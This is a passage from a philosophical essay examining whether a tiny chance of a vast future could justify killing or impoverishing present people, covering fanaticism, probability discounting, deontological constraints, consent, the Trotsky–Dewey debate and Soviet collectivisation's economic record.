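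Russell accepts that both arguments look strong, but he shows that the general principles behind them cannot be right. The argument about remote galaxies seems to rely on the principle that if one option is better than another, it stays better whatever happens far away. We can call the St Petersburg gamble W and add one extra coin toss. Gamble X saves one life if the extra coin lands heads. If it lands tails, X saves one fewer than twice the number of lives W saves. Gamble Y swaps the outcomes for heads and tails.

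| Result of W | X if the extra coin lands heads | Y if the extra coin lands heads | X and Y together | Two copies of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 |

If the extra coin lands tails, X and Y change places and the totals stay the same. Taken alone, X has a one-half chance of saving one life, a one-quarter chance of saving three and a one-eighth chance of saving seven. W has the same chances of saving two, four and eight, so it is better than X and, for the same reason, better than Y. The principle about faraway events then implies that a copy of W here and another in a distant galaxy are better than X here and Y there, even though the two pairs always save the same number of people.

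Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley has a similar weakness. It relies on the principle that if one option would be no better than another whatever we learned, it is no better now. Fanaticism itself violates that principle, because it allows gambles that are better than any of their possible results.

Russell can rebuild both arguments from narrower principles. For example, the principle about faraway events causes no contradiction if it covers only gambles with finitely many possible results, and it still implies fanaticism. But once the general principle has failed, it is hard to see why the narrow one should be true. Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is correct, and that "the ethics of huge numbers is deeply weird". In a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson argues that his premises survive these objections. Fanaticism remains a serious view with respectable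 arguments, but a view this disputed is a very weak basis for killing 8 billion people.

### Ignoring tiny chances

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019, partly on the grounds that we only live once. Nobody lives long enough to take as many gambles with tiny odds as it would take to make winning one likely.

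Wilkinson replies that moral decisions are different because many people make them. If everyone backs long shots, some will succeed, and the world as a whole will benefit. This is a fair answer for charity, since a thousand foundations can back a thousand different projects. It does not help someone who defends a transition that would kill everyone, because humanity could take that gamble only once.

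Wilkinson also argues that our intuitions about small chances are unreliable. In studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million, and some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. People are clearly wrong to ignore risks of 1 percent in these cases, but it doesn't follow that they are wrong to ignore one chance in a trillion.

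A more technical difficulty is that almost any event has a tiny probability if we describe it in enough detail. An even chance of ten happy years includes countless ways those years might go, each extremely unlikely, so someone who ignored every unlikely outcome would have to ignore all of them. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends Monton's view against this objection. To avoid the problem, Beckstead and Thomas suggest ranking the possible results from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes at each end, except to break ties.

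Even the repaired version needs a cut-off. If it is one in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough good can still outweigh any sure good, and that gamble hardly seems more sensible than those just below the cut-off. Also, a probability just below the cut-off of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives would be no better than a probability just above it of creating one. *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) argues that people who discount small probabilities to zero are open to *money pumps*, which are series of trades that exploit them, as the devil's fee does. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any procedure for deciding which small chances to ignore will lead to either fanatical verdicts or circular preferences.

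Tarsney's more important point in practice is that real choices rarely involve a tiny chance of something that would otherwise be impossible. A voter's candidate already has a reasonable chance of winning, and one more vote raises it slightly. Similarly, humanity already has a reasonable chance of surviving. If a transition raises that chance from 50 percent to 50.0000000001 percent, neither probability is small, so a rule for ignoring small probabilities may not apply, even though the transition makes the same one-in-a-trillion difference as before. A *Summary* of another of Kosonen's papers likewise reports that discounting tiny probabilities protects us from the mugger but does not undermine the case for focusing on the far future.

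Tarsney proves that a fully general rule against making a substantial sacrifice for a tiny *difference* in probability conflicts with three modest assumptions: that preferences don't go round in a circle, that a gamble which is certain to turn out better is better, and that any outcome could be improved or made worse. He recommends a middle position in which rationality requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite. If he is right, people who refuse to sacrifice 8 billion lives for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vast future are not making a mistake in reasoning, but they cannot prove that a fanatic is making one.

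### Limiting value or avoiding risk

Another way to avoid this problem is to put an upper limit on how good the future can be. If the best possible future is worth at most a million times as much as the lives of the present 8 billion, no chance smaller than one in a million can justify killing them. The limit is hard to set, because lowering it makes strange results like the one with the extra second of misery more common, and raising it allows smaller chances to outweigh near-certain harm.

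It is also harder to believe in a limit on how bad things can be, because the billionth person in agony suffers just as much as the first. If only goodness has a limit, a tiny chance of vast misery can outweigh any possible gain, which makes a gamble on a vast future much harder to defend.

Some theorists have adopted limits on value mainly to avoid the infinite totals that gambles like St Petersburg produce. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) argues that this is premature, because mathematicians have number systems with many different infinite values. His method gives the St Petersburg gamble an infinite value, ω, and gives a version with doubled prizes 2ω, so we can compare them. This weakens one reason for limiting value, but it does not help against fanaticism, because one trillionth of ω is still greater than any finite number.

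Ordinary caution about risk may not be enough to stop a tiny chance of a vast future from outweighing near-certain harm. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious person gives extra weight to worse results, for example by squaring the probability of success. One chance in a trillion then counts as one in 10²⁴. The future would have to contain 8 × 10³³ lives, instead of 8 × 10²¹, to outweigh the present 8 billion. Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² lives would still be more than enough.

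Caution can also have a much more disturbing result, since Pettigrew argues that a risk-averse person should prefer to hasten human extinction. In *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, he points out that most efforts to make a long happy future more likely also make a long miserable one more likely, though by less. Such efforts may make the future long without making it happy, as he explains in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022). Someone who maximises expected value, by contrast, can accept this risk.

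An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a long happy future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a long miserable future −100. The risk-weighted value is then −100, plus 100 times the squared chance of avoiding the miserable future, plus 100 times the squared chance of the happy one.

| Option | Happy | Extinct | Miserable | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
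| Change nothing | 50% | 40% | 10% | 40 | 6.0 |
| Make extinction less likely | 53% | 35% | 12% | 41 | 5.5 |
| Make extinction more likely | 47% | 45% | 8% | 39 | 6.7 |
| Make misery less likely | 51% | 40% | 9% | 42 | 8.8 |

Making extinction less likely is an improvement by expected value, but the cautious rule favours making it more likely. Many people would reject the rule for that reason, though Pettigrew argues that morality requires us to be risk-averse. The last row shows a better option for a cautious person, if it exists in practice. Moving a single percentage point of probability from misery to happiness does more good than any of the changes to the risk of extinction. Risk aversion is a poor defence of a dead zone that is supposed to lead to something wonderful, because the rule gives so much weight to the chance that it leads to something terrible.

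### When the dead zone might be permanent

An old reply to Pascal's wager is that there may be other gods, including one who punishes people for believing in order to win a bet. An infinite reward on one side does not settle the matter if there may be an infinite reward or punishment on the other. Likewise, a tiny chance that early harm leads to a vast future does not settle whether to accept the harm if the harm might also prevent such a future.

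The example of the 8 billion assumed that the vast civilisation could not arise without the transition, so the advocate had the whole future to gain and nothing comparable to lose. But anyone who insists that we take one chance in a trillion seriously can hardly deny that humanity has some chance of building such a civilisation by a gentler route, which killing everyone would put at risk.

The risk is especially clear if the dead zone might never end. Suppose that without the transition, humanity has a 60 percent chance of a vast good future. If humanity or some successor recovered from the transition, that chance would rise to 61 percent, but there is a 2 percent chance that neither ever would. The chance of a vast good future with the transition is therefore 98 percent of 61 percent, or about 59.8 percent. So the transition would kill 8 billion people and also make a vast good future less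 likely.

Making the future larger does not help the advocate here. If the good future contains 10²⁴ lives, the transition loses about 2 × 10²¹ of them in expectation. If it contains a million times as many, the expected loss is a million times as great. Size would favour the transition only if the chance of permanent failure were below about 1.6 percent, and then it would favour it just as strongly. (In the earlier break-even example, too, a small risk to the baseline future added a great deal to the harm.)

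The next table shows how small a difference in the chance of a good future would be worth as much as 8 billion lives. Its three population figures come from work by Greaves and MacAskill.

| Lives in the good future | Difference in probability worth 8 billion lives |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 1 in 12,500 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 in 125 million |
| 10²⁴ | 1 in 125 trillion |

By this calculation, a transition would be worth the deaths if it raised the chance of a good future by more than the amount shown. Lowering the chance by that amount would double the total harm. The larger the future, the less the certain harm counts compared with the transition's effect on the chance of a good future. An astronomically large future therefore favours the transition only if the transition makes a good future more likely.

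*Negative fanaticism* is the view that we should accept any finite loss to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome. Russell thinks this view and fanaticism about good outcomes naturally go together, though not by logical necessity. An advocate who relies on a tiny chance of countless happy lives should therefore also consider the tiny chance that the successors will live in torment.

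### Can anyone estimate the difference?

Some differences are large enough to judge. A nuclear war that destroyed most cities would probably make a good future less likely, because it would kill people and destroy knowledge and institutions that the survivors would need. A dead zone does the same kind of damage by definition. An advocate has to find a benefit big enough to make up for that damage and show that the benefit is more than a possibility.

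Very small differences are hard to detect. A medical trial would need more than a million patients in each group to detect reliably that a drug raises survival from 90 to 90.1 percent. No such trial can be run on humanity's future, so estimates have to come from models and judgement. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* warns that these models usually multiply a series of guesses, so one missing factor can reverse the answer. For example, supporting Ukraine might raise the risk of nuclear war with Russia, but abandoning it might encourage other rulers to make nuclear threats, which would raise the risk later. The essay also argues that when an option looks many thousands of times better than everything else, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the estimate.

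Tarsney also mentions that if history is sensitive enough to small changes, every choice we make may have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. The difference between these chances would decide whether the choice was good, and it could be far too small for anyone to find.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a reason, independent of Monton's, to treat some tiny probabilities as zero. Our evidence is usually too coarse to tell us what these probabilities are, even though they may matter a great deal in principle. Similar reasoning can apply to tiny differences in probability. If a forecaster says that a transition would raise the chance of a good future by one in a trillion, but could as easily have said that it would lower it by the same amount, the number gives us no reason to go ahead, and the deaths of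 8 billion people remain a reason not to.

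## May people be harmed for a better future even when the sums favour it?

Suppose a forecaster could make the estimate after all, and it favoured the transition. On the total view, for instance, path B is about nine times as good as path A, even though 8 billion people die early in path B. Many people would still deny that anyone may kill the 8 billion. They can accept the figures, because their objection is about what people may do to one another.

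### Constraints on harming

A *side constraint* is a limit on what someone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good the goal. Philosophers call theories with such limits *deontological*. The magistrate who may not hang an innocent man to stop a riot is under a side constraint, which is more than a strong reason to minimise killings. As Piers Rawling explains in *Deontology*, some deontologists think you may not kill an innocent person even if that is the only way to stop other people murdering many more. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would reply that if murder is so bad, we should have as few murders as possible, even if we have to commit one ourselves.

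Most deontologists also think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them. Pushing a man into a river, for example, is worse than not pulling him out. People can also die because a transition is refused, and Bostrom weighs the 170,000 people who die every day against the people a failed superintelligence would kill, as if the deaths counted equally. A deontologist would say that people who launch a superintelligence that fails have killed its victims, while people who wait have failed to save those who die in the meantime. Waiting may still be wrong, but more people would have to die from waiting than from launching for it to be as wrong.

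A third distinction is between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. A pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing that the blast will kill people next door, does something different from a pilot who bombs their homes to frighten the enemy into surrender. One test is whether the plan would still work if the victims escaped. The attack on the factory would, but the attack on the homes would fail because it relies on killing people to frighten the enemy.

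A regime that spreads a deadly virus because it thinks a much smaller population would build a better society is using the deaths as a means. If it instead runs a huge industrial programme whose fumes kill just as many people, the deaths are a side effect, which is easier to defend, though the programme still kills people who never agreed to it. This distinction is a problem for anyone who defends an early catastrophe by its later benefits, because they have to claim that the loss causes those benefits or makes them possible. The more directly the deaths bring about the better future, for example by removing people who would have obstructed it, the more clearly they are a means and the harder they are to justify.

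Transitions that impoverish people are more mixed. A government that freezes pensions to pay for power stations is usually failing to help people, whereas one that seizes farmers' grain and sells it abroad, as happened under forced collectivisation, is harming them. The second government could say that the hunger was a side effect because it wanted only the grain, but that defence is weak if the grain was all the farmers had to eat. Yet almost everyone accepts taxes, which also take people's property without each person's consent, so a constraint against impoverishing people must depend on how much they lose.

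A transition that only imposes risk may end up harming nobody. Suppose a laboratory switches on a machine that has one chance in a thousand of killing everyone. A rule against ever risking another person's death would forbid driving, so deontologists have to allow some risks. But if they allow every risk below a fixed probability, people can repeatedly take small risks that add up to a large one. A thousand such machines, switched on one after another, would have about a 63 percent chance of killing everyone. Drivers can also defend the risks they impose on the grounds that they all expose one another to similar dangers and all get to use the roads, but the laboratory's owners can't use this defence if they keep most of the profits.

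Constraints may also protect people who don't exist yet. Giacomo Floris argues in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* (2026) that people in the distant future already have some rights, because we expect them to exist. If so, a transition that made several generations miserable before things improved would wrong those generations, even if it harmed no one now alive.

### When enough is at stake

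An absolute constraint is hard to accept when the stakes are high enough. Many people who would never hang a man to stop a riot would reluctantly kill one innocent person if that were the only way to save a billion. *Threshold deontology* allows for this by holding that a constraint applies only until enough is at stake.

Critics ask where the threshold is. If we may kill one person to save a million, it seems strange that we may not do so to save 999,999. This is a real puzzle, but it doesn't refute the idea of a threshold, since baldness has no exact cutoff either. A bigger problem is that the numbers in arguments about the far future are large enough to pass almost any threshold. Suppose we may kill only if we save a million lives for each one we take. Killing 8 billion people would then require a benefit of 8 × 10¹⁵ lives. If the future might contain 10²⁴ lives, a transition that killed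 8 billion people would meet this standard by raising the chance of such a future by just one in 125 million.

A threshold deontologist can avoid this by being stricter about what counts towards the threshold. In the usual examples, somebody breaks a constraint to save people who would otherwise die in a disaster, such as a bomb going off in a city. The 800 billion people on path B are in no such danger. A threshold deontologist can therefore hold that constraints give way when enough people would otherwise die, but never for the sake of creating new people. That would rule out path B without requiring us to let a billion people die to avoid killing one. It would not rule out a transition that killed some people to prevent the extinction of everyone alive.

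### The stakes argument

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill argue that the size of the future affects our duties as well as the value of outcomes. They start from the claim that, in the most important decisions we face today, the best options are those that are best for the far future. It doesn't follow that we must choose those options, because morality might forbid them or let us favour our own interests instead. They therefore add the premise that when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side constraint applies and the personal sacrifice is fairly small, we ought to do something close to the best we can.

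They support this premise with familiar cases. Most people think Kant was wrong to say you may not lie even to save a friend's life. In wartime, people lose freedoms they normally have, such as buying luxuries or living with their families. Greaves and MacAskill then apply the premise to decisions about charitable giving and careers. Giving to one charity instead of another breaks no constraint, and they think most people in rich countries could do much more for the far future without an unreasonable sacrifice.

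Charlotte Unruh thinks even this is too strong. In her view, we have to help others often enough but may choose whom we help and how. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *In defense of stakes sensitivity* with the case of a person who could save someone from drowning just by pressing a button that summons a robot lifeguard. It would hardly be decent for someone devoted to the cause of music to refuse because saving a swimmer does nothing for music.

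Whoever wins that dispute, the argument does not justify harming people for the sake of the future, since it covers only cases without serious side constraints. Chappell points out that even someone who thinks some acts are always wrong could accept it. But according to Mogensen's *Staking Our Future*, an earlier version relied on the principle that when stakes are high, constraints and prerogatives alike "tend to be insignificant in comparison". One could use that principle to argue for killing people as easily as for giving to a different charity.

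The revised argument can still be used to defend harm. In their conclusion, Greaves and MacAskill write that a plausible theory becomes "more consequentialist in output as the axiological stakes get higher". If that applies to serious constraints as well as minor ones, a future of astronomical value could override all of them. Anyone who thinks we have a duty to benefit the future but may not kill for it therefore has to explain why serious constraints are different.

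One explanation comes from the philosopher David Wiggins, as described by Chappell. Wiggins thinks the duty to help others is limited by its nature, so that it gives us no reason at all to commit an atrocity, even one that would have the best results in the long run. On this view, the good of the far future doesn't count when we are deciding whether to kill people, however large that future is. But if the duty to help gives no reason to break a serious constraint, it gives none even when a billion living people will die unless we break it, so Wiggins would need some other reason to allow that.

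### Does longtermism license atrocities?

Torres thinks longtermism is dangerous whatever its defenders say about constraints. In the Current Affairs essay *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), Torres wrote that longtermism contains "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe". Torres quotes Bostrom, who described a disaster that destroyed civilisation but left humanity able to recover as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Bostrom did not recommend massacres, but Torres fears that people who learn to see past atrocities as small on the scale of the cosmos will find it easier to excuse new ones.

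Häggström imagines the head of the CIA telling the president that somewhere in Germany a lunatic is building a doomsday weapon, with one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. If the future would otherwise contain 10¹⁴ lives, a low figure in this literature, the expected loss is 100 million lives. That is more than the population of Germany, so a president who relied on this calculation alone might decide to destroy the country with nuclear weapons.

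The president has probably done the sum badly, because a nuclear attack on Germany could start a wider war and make extinction more likely. But this objection makes the lives of 80 million people depend on someone remembering to include that risk.

Greaves and MacAskill deal with the charge in a footnote about the French Revolution. They argue that even if the Revolution had good long-term effects by making the world more liberal and democratic, this did not justify the guillotine. One reason they give is that constraints against such serious wrongs are plausibly absolute or nearly so, or at least that it takes more than a better expected outcome to override them. The other is that there will almost always be another way to do about as much long-term good without the atrocity. They write that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

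So the charge is unfair if it means that these two philosophers endorse atrocities. But their first reason is a judgement about constraints, which someone could reject while keeping the rest of their view, and which a consequentialist would have to reject. Their second reason, a claim about history and the available alternatives, is usually true, but people who carry out atrocities tend to be convinced that theirs is the exception. Torres worries about how people would use the idea, and a footnote has limited influence over that.

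### Adding up small claims

A different objection is that the stakes argument adds up tiny benefits to huge numbers of people and treats the sum as one enormous benefit. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Emma Curran (2025) imagines a bystander who sees an unconscious man lying on a railway track. The bystander can stop the approaching train, but that will make all its passengers late. She ought to stop it, however many passengers there are. If we added up their inconvenience, though, it would outweigh the man's life once there were enough passengers.

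One reason not to add up the delays is what philosophers call the *separateness of persons*. Each passenger is a little late, and nobody experiences the total. Weighing the total against the man's death treats the passengers as one giant person who suffers all the delays. Curran also reports the view that even considering such small complaints when the man's life is at stake is disrespectful to him. Some deontologists therefore compare people's claims one at a time. Others add up claims only if each is serious enough to be relevant to the largest one, so saving ten people from paralysis could take priority over saving one from death.

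Curran then considers a philanthropist, Arthur, who could pay for treatment that is almost certain to save ten dying patients, or fund research on AI security. The research would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills all 100 million people in a country from ten in ten million to five in ten million. It would save 50 lives in expectation, but reduce each person's risk of death by only one in two million. Each person's claim to that help is very weak compared with the claim of a patient who will certainly die without treatment. A risk that small also doesn't excuse people from helping others. A man who sees a child choking across the road should cross to help, despite a tiny chance that a car will hit him.

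In an AI catastrophe, either all 100 million people in the country die or none do, so there is no outcome in which Arthur saves 50 people, and he almost certainly saves nobody. He therefore can't be told to think about the 50 people he would save, whoever they turn out to be. That answer would work if each person faced a separate risk, because about 50 more of them would then survive.

This reasoning can also lead to very unattractive conclusions. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes a city of 10 million people beneath a volcano that has a 0.05 percent chance of killing them all. A government can either protect the city or pay to cure one dying man, Donald. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but comparing individual claims seems to favour Donald. Curran calls this "a hard bullet" to bite. She answers that a government protects many places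 from many disasters, and can expect the whole programme to save lives even if each project on its own probably won't.

Greaves and MacAskill also think the objection proves too much. A British man deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could make only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects, but he may still have had a duty to fight. They admit that, unlike Arthur, he could do so without abandoning a large number of identifiable people. Heikkinen, who traces the conflict to their premise about stakes, advises longtermists to argue against limits on adding up claims instead of trying to accommodate them.

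Curran is writing about whom to help, but if slightly improving many people's prospects can't justify leaving ten patients to die, it can hardly justify killing them. Suppose a transition kills everyone now alive for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vast future. Each future person would gain, in expectation, a trillionth of an 80-year life, or about 0.0025 seconds, while each living person would lose 40 years.

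The objection is much weaker against path B, where the future is certain. Each of the 800 billion gets a life of 80 good years, twice what each of the 8 billion loses. If never being born counted as losing those years, comparing claims one at a time would favour path B. Curran avoids this difficulty by assuming that the same number of people will exist whatever we do, and that they have ordinary claims to our help. Rejecting path B requires either a constraint against killing or the person-affecting view that nobody has a claim to be created.

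### Would consent make it permissible?

People can waive the constraints that protect them. A boxer agrees to be hit, and a volunteer in a vaccine trial agrees to a risk for the benefit of strangers. Actual consent could therefore justify a dangerous transition if everyone affected understood the danger and accepted it. Such consent is realistic for a few thousand volunteers who want to settle another planet, or for adults who choose to upload their minds, but impossible to get from 8 billion people, many of whom are small children.

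An advocate might say that people would agree if asked. Doctors rely on this kind of hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious patient, but they do so because they can't ask, and they try to work out what that particular patient would want. When people are able to answer, guessing what they would say can't replace asking them.

Another version imagines people choosing fairly because they don't know who they will be. Someone who might be anyone on path B has about a 1 percent chance of being among the 8 billion who die early. If she knows she will exist on either path, she should prefer path A, since it gives her an average of 80 good years instead of 79.6. If she might never exist, path B looks far better, because it has more than nine times as many lives. Hypothetical consent therefore supports either the average view or the total view, depending on how we describe the choice,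 and gives us no independent reason to think that the 8 billion have agreed to anything.

Häggström wants majority consent before anyone launches a superintelligence. This is the ordinary way to settle matters on which a community has to act together, and it is most convincing when everyone faces a similar risk and nobody can opt out. But a majority can't authorise everything. If 51 villagers vote to kill the other 49 and share their land, the vote doesn't make the killing any less wrong. Counting the votes of future people wouldn't change this. On path B they would outnumber people now alive by a hundred to one, but they would be voting to kill people who could never have harmed them.

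### A gain that could compensate, and one that does

Economists often judge a policy by a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose a new railway is worth 100 million pounds to the towns along its route but costs the local boatmen 30 million pounds in lost trade. The railway passes because the towns could cover the boatmen's loss and still keep 70 million pounds. It passes even if the towns pay nothing and the boatmen are ruined.

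The usual defence of the test is that a country carries out many projects, and people who lose from one will probably gain from another. That may be true of a boatman who can take the train to a better job, but not of someone who starves during the first project. The test is also hard to apply to killing. A worker may accept an extra 1,000 pounds a year for a one-in-10,000 risk of death, but that doesn't mean he would accept 10 million pounds for certain death, and there may be no sum he would accept. Money for his children might be a great comfort to him beforehand, but it would not give him back the years he lost.

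It is easier to compensate people whom a transition impoverishes than people whom it kills. Later generations can't send anything back in time, but a government can borrow from abroad to feed its people now and leave their richer descendants to repay the debt. The world as a whole has no one to borrow from, though it can invest less in other things and leave the future with fewer roads and more of whatever the transition produces. Leaders who are confident that the future will be much richer have little excuse for making the poor pay for it today.

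None of these methods works for the dead, because the later people on path B cannot pay them, no matter how rich path B becomes.

### Trotsky and Dewey

A famous argument about sacrificing people for a revolution began as a quarrel over Stalin. In 1937 the American philosopher John Dewey headed a commission that cleared Leon Trotsky of the charges made at the Moscow trials. The following year, Trotsky published *Their Morals and Ours* to answer critics who said his methods in power had been no better than Stalin's. Dewey replied in the same magazine. According to George Novack (1965), Trotsky wanted to respond but was too busy with other work.

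Trotsky accepted that revolution involves terrible acts. He wrote that civil war with modern weapons is impossible without killing old people and children, so anyone who wanted the Spanish Republic to defeat Franco had to accept such killing. He took "full responsibility" for a 1919 decree that allowed the Soviet government to hold the relatives of its own military commanders hostage in case the commanders changed sides. But he denied that similar acts are always equally wrong, arguing that a slave who uses violence to break his chains is not the moral equal of the owner who used violence to put them on.

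He did not accept every means, either. For him, the end that justifies the means is greater human power over nature and the abolition of people's power over one another. Workers Vanguard's *On Revolutionary Morality* (2006) reprints a passage in which he ruled out methods that turn workers against one another or "attempt to make the masses happy without their participation". That last condition is close to a requirement of consent, and most schemes for a dead zone would fail it.

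Replying to Trotsky in *On Their Morals and Ours*, Dewey (1938) rejected absolute moral rules as firmly as Trotsky did, and agreed that only consequences can justify a means. New Politics' *Revisiting Their Morals and Ours* notes that Dewey's main objection was to Trotsky's choice of class struggle as the means, which Trotsky had not properly defended. Dewey distinguished the end people have in mind from the end they actually bring about. A method could be justified only by evidence that it will in fact liberate mankind, not by the hope that it will, and finding that evidence means comparing its effects with those of other methods.

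Dewey argued that Trotsky had not done this, because he deduced his method from class struggle, which Trotsky called "the law of all laws". Dewey compared him to a doctor so sure of a law of biology that he deduces the only possible cure from it and never checks whether patients recover. Even if class struggle were the law of history, it would not follow that it leads to liberation, or that one way of conducting it is better than another.

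Trotsky wrote that the hostage decree led to hardly any executions, and that harsher measures from the start would have saved hundreds of thousands of lives. If that were true, it would matter a great deal by Dewey's standard. But Trotsky asserted this without evidence, and it is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Greaves and MacAskill make the opposite sort of claim, that France could have had democracy without the Terror, and it needs evidence too.

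Dewey's standard does not protect a person whose death really would help to liberate mankind. Someone who believes in side constraints will think he should have refused outright instead of asking for evidence. In practice, though, his demand for evidence is very hard to meet for a transition on the scale of path B, because nobody can test a dead zone on a few civilisations first.

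## What happened when governments imposed sacrifice for a promised future?

Nobody has tried a dead zone, but several twentieth-century governments imposed smaller catastrophes on their own people and promised them a better future. The two deadliest were Soviet collectivisation and China's Great Leap Forward. In both, the state took grain from farming families to pay for industry, and millions starved. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) reports that about 70 million people died of famine in the twentieth century, more than 60 percent of them in economies without markets.

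### Stalin's tribute from the peasants

In 1928 most Soviet peasants still farmed their own plots. Under the New Economic Policy, which Lenin had introduced in 1921 to revive the country after a civil war, they paid a tax and could sell what was left. Stalin wanted heavy industry to grow faster than he thought this system could support. In July 1928 he told the party's Central Committee that peasants had to pay an extra tax, a kind of "tribute", for the time being. In February 1931 he said the country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up within ten years or be crushed, an argument people still quote in his defence.

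The Soviet leaders knew of a less harmful route. Nikolai Bukharin, one of the most senior, wanted to keep NEP, pay peasants better prices for their grain and industrialise more slowly, but he lost. From the winter of 1929, officials forced families into collective farms, which had to deliver quotas of grain to the state. In 1930 and 1931 they deported about 1.8 million people as *kulaks*, supposedly rich peasants. Many families killed their animals rather than surrender them, and the country lost about half its plough horses.

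Harvests were poor in 1931 and 1932, but the Soviet state kept collecting grain and exported more than a million tonnes in 1932 and again in 1933. In January 1933 it barred starving peasants from leaving Ukraine to look for food. Estimates of famine deaths across the Soviet Union run from about 5 million to more than 8 million. The historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, whom Meng and colleagues cite, put the toll at up to 6.5 million. Nearly 4 million people died in Ukraine and about 1.5 million in Kazakhstan, where officials took nomadic families' herds and forced the families to settle. The Kazakhs lost more than a third of their people.

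Soviet industry did grow. By 1940 the country had new steelworks, tractor plants and arms factories, and millions of young peasants had moved to jobs in the cities. But the prosperity meant to repay the tribute never came on the promised scale. *New Russian Economic History*, by Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, finds that Russia has significantly underperformed the advanced economies throughout its history. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, less than sixty years after the famine.

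### Would Russia have grown without Stalin?

We still need to know whether Stalin's policies made the survivors richer or poorer than they would otherwise have been. In *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*, Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013) tried to find out with a model of an economy that has two sectors, farming and industry. They collected data for 1885–1913 and 1928–1940 and used the model to work out how productive each sector was in each period, and how large the barriers were that kept workers and capital from moving to where they would produce more. Economists call these barriers wedges. For example, if a factory worker produces three times as much as a farm worker and people still stay on the farm, there must be a large barrier between the two jobs.

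They then compared the economy under Stalin with how it would have developed if the tsarist trends had continued. Most of the barriers rose until 1935 and then fell, while productivity generally stayed below its pre-war trend. Compared with the tsarist path, Stalin's policies caused a loss equivalent to 24 percent of people's consumption from 1928 to 1940. After 1941 they brought a gain equivalent to 16 percent, because so many workers had already moved into industry. For somebody born in 1928, the two effects almost cancelled out, leaving a lifetime loss of 1 percent.

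The economists answer with "a definite 'no'", even on assumptions biased in Stalin's favour. A loss of 1 percent is weak support for so firm an answer, since slightly different assumptions about the years after 1941 could turn it into a small gain. The gain is also a projection from the model rather than a record of how people lived after the war.

But this figure leaves out the famine and the terror, as Cheremukhin and colleagues point out. A death toll of 6.5 million was about 4 percent of the population, and each of those people lost all their future consumption rather than 1 percent of it. Even an average lifetime gain of 1 percent would not have described what happened to those who starved in 1933. The average also doesn't show how unevenly the losses and gains were spread. A peasant who was 60 in 1928 could expect the losses and very little of the gain, while a child born in Moscow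 in 1941 got only the gain.

In *Farm to Factory* (2003), the economic historian Robert Allen reaches a much more favourable conclusion, that the Soviet Union was one of the most successful developing economies of the twentieth century. He thinks the tsarist trend is the wrong baseline because growth before 1913 depended on high grain prices and on railways and factories built behind tariffs, and would soon have run out. In his view, Russia would then have stayed poor, like many other countries outside Western Europe. He also recalculated Soviet consumption per head and found that it fell at first but was well above its 1928 level by the late 1930s.

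*Imperial Russia was doing fine without the Soviets* disputes his baseline. It describes a country that attracted foreign capital, built heavy industry quickly by the standards of the time and showed signs of catching up with Western Europe. This is compatible with there having been a revolution, since people can revolt while the economy is growing, especially in the third year of a disastrous war. Studying the Soviet figures more closely can't settle the dispute, because it is about how Russia would have developed without the Soviets.

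Allen defends Soviet growth without defending the famine. *Farm to factory* includes computer simulations of other policies. In one, peasants keep their farms and sell their grain as they did under NEP, while the state invests heavily in industry and lets factories hire workers without having to make a profit. Industry then grows almost as fast as it did under Stalin. Collectivisation added a little growth by driving people off the land, but so many farm animals were lost that factories had to supply tractors to replace them. If Allen is right, Stalin's industrialisation succeeded, but the millions of deaths contributed hardly anything to it.

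Russia can be compared with a real country, Japan, instead of a simulated one. In 1913 Japan was about as poor as Russia and was also changing from an agricultural economy into an industrial one. The next table shows the growth of income per head in both countries, using estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

| Period | Russia and the Soviet Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 to 1940 | 56 percent | 44 percent |
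| 1913 to 1940 | 44 percent | 107 percent |

Stalin's record looks better than Japan's if the comparison starts in 1928, but Russia seems to have fallen far behind if it starts in 1913. Starting in 1928 is fairer to Stalin, who did not cause the collapse during the First World War and the civil war, while starting in 1913 is better for judging the Bolshevik revolution as a whole. Japan's path also caused harm, since by 1940 its government was fighting a brutal war of conquest in China.

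The best argument for Stalin is that the factories built in the 1930s armed the soldiers who drove out the German army, which invaded in June 1941, ten years after his warning. Cheremukhin and colleagues measure consumption, so their results leave out the value of tanks, although losing to Hitler would have cost the survivors far more than 24 percent of their income. This argument justifies a good deal of investment in heavy industry, but it justifies collectivisation only if the tanks depended on it, and Allen's simulation suggests that they mostly did not. Stalin also had much of the army's high command shot or imprisoned in 1937 and 1938, which is hard to explain as preparation for a war.

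### The Great Leap Forward

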